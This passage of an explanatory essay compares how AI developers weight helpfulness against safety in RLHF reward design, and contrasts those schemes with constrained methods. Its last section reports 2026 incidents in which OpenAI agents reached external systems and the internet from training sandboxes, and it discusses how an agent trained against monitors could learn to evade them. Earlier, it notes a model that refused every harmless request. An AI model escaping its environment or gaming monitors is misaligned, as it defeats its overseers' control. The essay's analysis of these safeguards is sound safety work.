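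Automatic judges don't settle the matter either. In LARA's tests, the Peking group's cost model rated the answers much safer as the multiplier rose, while GPT-4o mini's ratings of Best-of-N hardly changed between a multiplier of 0 and one of 2. The LARA researchers conclude that GPT merges helpfulness and harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models, and they recommend the learned models for checking the constraint. Their explanation is reasonable, but the same data would arise if the cost model were reacting to features of the text that don't make it more harmful. Only human judgements of the same answers could distinguish the two explanations.

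Adversarial prompts cause a different problem, because every guarantee here is about some distribution of prompts. Even a constraint on each response covers only the prompts that training can draw. If a certain attack makes up one in 10,000 prompts in a held-out test set, failing on it every time adds only 0.01 percentage points to a model's measured harm rate. No reasonable test would reject the model for that, but an attacker who knows the attack can use it every time.

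Attackers can also try many times. At SaP's average attack success rate of 11.8 percent for Qwen2-1.5B, 20 independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Even at the 0.26 percent measured for Llama2-7B, 500 independent attempts would have a 73 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer.

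## How large developers combine helpfulness and safety signals

The constrained language models described so far came from research groups, and most are small. The companies behind the most widely used assistants also came to score helpfulness and harm separately. But their published methods balance the two by combining the scores through a switch, a weighted sum or a product, and none sets a limit on average cost.

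### Separate data, then separate models

Developers first separated helpfulness and safety signals in the data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes early Anthropic assistants, crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness in one set of conversations and for harmlessness in another, where they also tried to provoke harmful answers. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, models trained on both sets were significantly more harmless than models trained only on the helpfulness set.

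When developers train on helpfulness and harm comparisons together, the balance between the two depends on the number and content of the comparisons of each kind, rather than on a chosen weight on harm. Bai and colleagues could correct this balance only by changing the data, and they updated their preference models and policies weekly with fresh feedback.

Even a small amount of safety data can have a large effect. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) added human safety comparisons to OpenAI's helpfulness data, making up about 1 percent of the total. The first model trained on the mixture refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Too few of the comparisons ranked refusing a harmless request as the worse answer, so the reward model scored such refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add bad refusals to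 the data by hand and train again.

DeepMind's Sparrow, a research assistant that could search the web, had a separate model for each signal. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Participants tried to make the assistant break one rule at a time, and their judgements trained a rule model to estimate the probability that it had done so. A second model learned which responses people preferred. The training reward added the two scores, with small extra rewards for valid and concise responses:

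$$R=\frac{R_{\text{pref}}-\mu_{\text{pref}}}{\sigma_{\text{pref}}}+\frac{\bar R_{\text{rule}}-\mu_{\text{rule}}}{\sigma_{\text{rule}}}.$$

$\bar R_{\text{rule}}$ is the average score over all rules, where higher means better compliance, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running means and standard deviations.

The normalization makes the weight on rules change during training. One point of rule score is worth $\sigma_{\text{pref}}/\sigma_{\text{rule}}$ points of preference, so if the model becomes more uniformly compliant and $\sigma_{\text{rule}}$ halves, the weight on rules doubles. Sparrow's weight depends on the spread of the scores rather than on a limit, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would fall once the model was safely under its limit.

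Averaging over rules also lets compliance with some rules offset a violation of another. With 22 rules scored 0.99 and one scored 0.01, the average is still 0.95. When Sparrow answers a user, it generates eight candidates and picks one by a stricter formula that uses the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is 0.81 in the same example. A flagrant violation of one rule therefore lowers the score more than it would under simple averaging, but it doesn't disqualify the response.

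Training on preferences alone made Sparrow more popular with raters but increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule reward and adversarial conversations produced the lowest violation rate, and raters still preferred the resulting model to the untrained one by a wide margin. Training did not improve compliance with some rules, including those against insults and medical advice. When participants looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained one that none of the specific rules covered.

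### Llama 2's switch

Meta's researchers gave a similar reason for training separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for a single model to judge both. The safety model picked the response annotators preferred in 64.5 percent of safety comparisons, and in 94.3 percent of those where they had rated one response significantly better.

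For a prompt $p$ and response $g$, the training program chose between the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1:

$$R_c(g|p)=\begin{cases}R_s(g|p) & \text{if } p \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(g|p)<0.15,\\ R_h(g|p) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers had tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The reward is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

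The combined score can drop sharply at the threshold. On an untagged prompt, a very helpful response with $R_h=0.9$ scores 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Before training, the program converts the result to log-odds, which turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.14 into $-1.8$ and 0.01 into $-4.6$, and then rescales it. The penalty therefore keeps growing as the safety score approaches zero. Above the threshold, a higher safety score doesn't raise the combined score, so very safe answers can't offset harmful ones, as they can under Safe RLHF's average.

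The 0.15 threshold is the closest thing to a cost limit in these early systems because it applies a fixed boundary to every response, but it decides only which score a response receives. The researchers report that the threshold has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on their safety test set, so it misses 45 percent of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the training would reward those missed responses purely for being helpful.

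### Rules added to the reward

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards put the safety signal into explicit statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. If $\phi_i$ are these probabilities and some combinations of them, the total reward for prompt $p$ and completion $c$ is

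$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

Mu and colleagues knew about constrained methods when they chose a weighted sum. Co-author Joshua Achiam co-invented CPO and co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, and the group cites Safe RLHF among earlier work that separates helpfulness from harmlessness.

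The weights $w_i$ are fixed before reinforcement learning starts. For example, for each prompt that the model should refuse, a language model writes one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure then looks for weights that give the better response in each pair at least 1 point more total reward than the worse one. In the earlier example of a dangerous question, the full answer has a reward of 3 and the refusal a reward of 1, so the rules must add at least 3 points more to the refusal than to the full answer. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because each type of response has only about 20 weights.

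OpenAI says that it keeps the rules strong enough to enforce its safety preferences but no stronger than needed, so that the reward model can still influence other qualities, such as writing style. This is close to what a Lagrange multiplier does, but the fitted weights put responses in the right order, while a multiplier controls how often the trained model gives each of them. Suppose that the reference model answers the dangerous question in full 80 percent of the time and that the refusal now leads by 1 point. The ranking is correct whatever the KL weight, but the best policy still gives the full answer 60 percent of the time with a KL weight of 1, and about 0.02 percent of the time with a KL weight of 0.1.

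Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, in a small version and one ten times larger. The results below are for medium-sized models on OpenAI's internal prompts. (The headings of the first two columns are the other way round in the paper's appendix, but its text and its results for larger models fit the order used here.)

| Training signal for safety | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
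|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules, small hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, large hand-set weights | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety comparisons | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

Mu and colleagues measure the balance between the two kinds of error with an F1 score that counts them equally, and the fitted weights score best. A designer who allowed forbidden content in at most 2 percent of responses would instead choose the large hand-set weights, which produce a model that refuses fewer harmless requests than the one trained on human comparisons. The practical case for a limit is that it can change which model a designer chooses.

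Mu and colleagues prefer rules to human preference data mainly because rules are precise and easy to update. When the policy changes, the team can edit a rule, whereas it might have to discard or relabel human data. For instance, some annotators had favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. The method required people to label only 518 completions. Its main weakness is that it works best for behaviour a grader can check, and Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to apply to something like essay quality. The grader also has to be capable, as the largest one judged 93.6 percent of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8 percent.

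### Safe-completions and the product of two scores

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its response is safe. Earlier models learned to decide whether to comply with a prompt or refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the earlier approach can work badly. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

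Under the newer method, safe-completions, one model scores how well a response complies with OpenAI's safety policy, with $s=1$ for full compliance, $s=0$ for a severe or definite violation, and values in between for borderline cases. Another scores helpfulness $h$, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

A response can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safe alternative. The method applies to safety-related prompts and follows supervised training that teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a restricted answer and a refusal.

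The second kind of helpfulness matters because, under the product, a safe response that is no use to anyone scores zero, just as a severe violation does. If the only safe option were a bare refusal that scored close to zero, training would hardly favour it over a dangerous answer. Suppose again that the reference model answers a dangerous question in full 80 percent of the time, that the full answer has $s=0$, and that the KL weight is 0.1. If the refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1, the best policy still gives the dangerous answer 60 percent of the time. If the refusal offers good alternatives and has a helpfulness of 0.4, the share falls to 7 percent. With a weighted sum, the designer can instead make the penalty on harm as large as necessary.

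Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", and OpenAI's companion announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, calls the penalty on violations a "safety constraint". However, the reward $h \cdot s$ doesn't impose a constraint, because a violation can earn more than a compliant answer. A full answer with a borderline violation, say $h=1$ and $s=0.5$, earns 0.5. A compliant overview earns more than that if $h=0.6$ but less if $h=0.4$, and in the second case the best policy would give the violating answer. The penalty for a given loss of safety also depends on how helpful the response is. Lowering $s$ by 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.09 when helpfulness is 0.9 but by only 0.02 when helpfulness is 0.2.

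The product has two advantages over a limit on average cost. The safety score is capped at 1, so making a harmless answer even more harmless doesn't increase the reward. The best response to one prompt also doesn't depend on the other prompts, whereas it does under Safe RLHF's limit on the average.

The controlled experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained with safe-completions and the other with refusal training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions, also did better on both measures than o3, which used refusal training, though the two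 differ in many other ways.

The severity of the remaining failures changed more. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent for o3. Safe RLHF's cost model can also distinguish more harmful responses from less harmful ones, but a limit on the share of unsafe responses would not reflect a reduction in their severity.

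Yuan and colleagues cite Safe RLHF as an alternative way to balance the two goals, but they did not compare the product with it. Their experiments are good evidence for judging responses instead of requests, but they provide almost no evidence for or against using a constraint. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) describes a growing body of research on informative safe responses and proposes making refusals more constructive while keeping the refusal boundary.

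### A safety signal without a limit

The table asks of each developer's method the questions that matter for a CMDP.

| Method | Separate safety signal | Stated limit | Weight adjusted in training | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data (2022) | In the data | None | No, but new data every week | None |
| Sparrow (2022) | Rule model | None | By normalization only | None |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Safety reward model | 0.15 per response, which only switches scores | No | None |
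| Rule-Based Rewards (2024) | Graded statements | None | No, fitted beforehand | None |
| Safe-completions (2025) | Safety score | None | No | None |

No large developer is known to have reported using a constrained or Lagrangian method on a released model, open-weight or closed. The Beaver models from Safe RLHF are public, but they come from a university group. The lack of reports is weak evidence about what companies do, because most training recipes, including those for 2026 models, are unpublished. System cards, the reports that accompany new models, generally contain much more about test results than about reward formulas. Yuan and colleagues cite the February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes a preference for responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. In their reading, this objective implicitly balances helpfulness and policy compliance.

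A developer that publishes a model's weights may not publish its full training method either. *AutoRule* (2025), which extracts rules for training automatically, describes rule-based methods as largely proprietary, with few public sets of rules. It reports that DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, prioritized rule-based criteria over learned reward models when training DeepSeek-R1 to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward.

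The developers mostly explain their choices by the kind of signals they wanted. Meta wanted each reward model to have a simpler task. Mu and colleagues wanted rules that they could check and edit. Yuan and colleagues wanted a reward that is high only when a response is both safe and useful. None of them argues that a constraint would have worked worse, and a constraint is compatible with all of these aims. For example, OpenAI could keep the same graders, use $1-s$ as a cost signal, set a limit on its average and adjust a multiplier to enforce that limit.

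A constrained formulation would let the company state a safety target in advance. The product $h\cdot s$ does not determine whether human reviewers will rate 90 percent or 99 percent of responses safe, so developers have to train a model to find out. An adjusted multiplier could also reduce the number of training runs, though Safe RLHF's comparison with fixed penalties is only weak evidence for this.

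Developers already adjust the balance by hand between runs. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model with human feedback, and Mu and colleagues describe an outer loop in which they evaluate the combined reward and change how they fit it. People make these adjustments more slowly than a Lagrange multiplier does, but they can notice that a model refuses everything or that a grader has misjudged a response. A multiplier responds only to the measured cost, even when the cost model flags harmless answers, as Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model does. Choosing the limit is also difficult, because a company would have to write down what rate of harmful responses it accepts, and on which prompts, and defend that number. The developers' papers don't discuss this, so it is unclear whether the difficulty deters them from using a constraint.

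### Agents that left their training environments

Ray and colleagues argued for constraints in 2019 partly because they expected training to move from simulators into the real world. By 2026 it had come close to doing so, with language models rather than robots. Developers were training these models to act as agents that run code and use software tools, inside environments that were supposed to be closed.

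These environments served the same purpose as simulators for walking robots, where a mistake during training harms nobody. But the boundary failed during internal cybersecurity testing, when an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI calls the July 2026 events the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the firm that hosts many public AI models.

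In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, restricted network access and reduced standing privileges. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models of a certain capability use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

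In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents test the defences, fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

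These accounts mention no cost signal in the reward, no cost limit and no multiplier. OpenAI lists alignment, monitoring and security among its safeguards, so it may penalize unauthorized actions during training without having described this. But the measures it reports act on the environment and the running system, much as the old control rules at the cooling plants stayed in place beneath the learned controller.

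A limit on expected cost would have been a poor substitute for them. Suppose one training episode in a million reaches an outside system, at a cost of 1. The average cost is then 0.000001, well under any limit a learner could measure reliably, so the multiplier would stay at zero until such episodes became common. CPO's check on each update has the same weakness, because nearly all the recorded episodes it relies on would show a cost of zero.

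The monitors' alerts could serve as a cost signal, since they already mark the actions that OpenAI wants to prevent. But an agent trained against a monitor could learn to favour the actions that the monitor misses, as it could with a learned cost model. Alerts would then become rarer even if the agent's behaviour had not improved, and staff would lose the measurement they rely on to stop a run.

Isolation works more like a safety filter, except that it depends on a correct configuration rather than a model of the machine. In September the configuration was wrong. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
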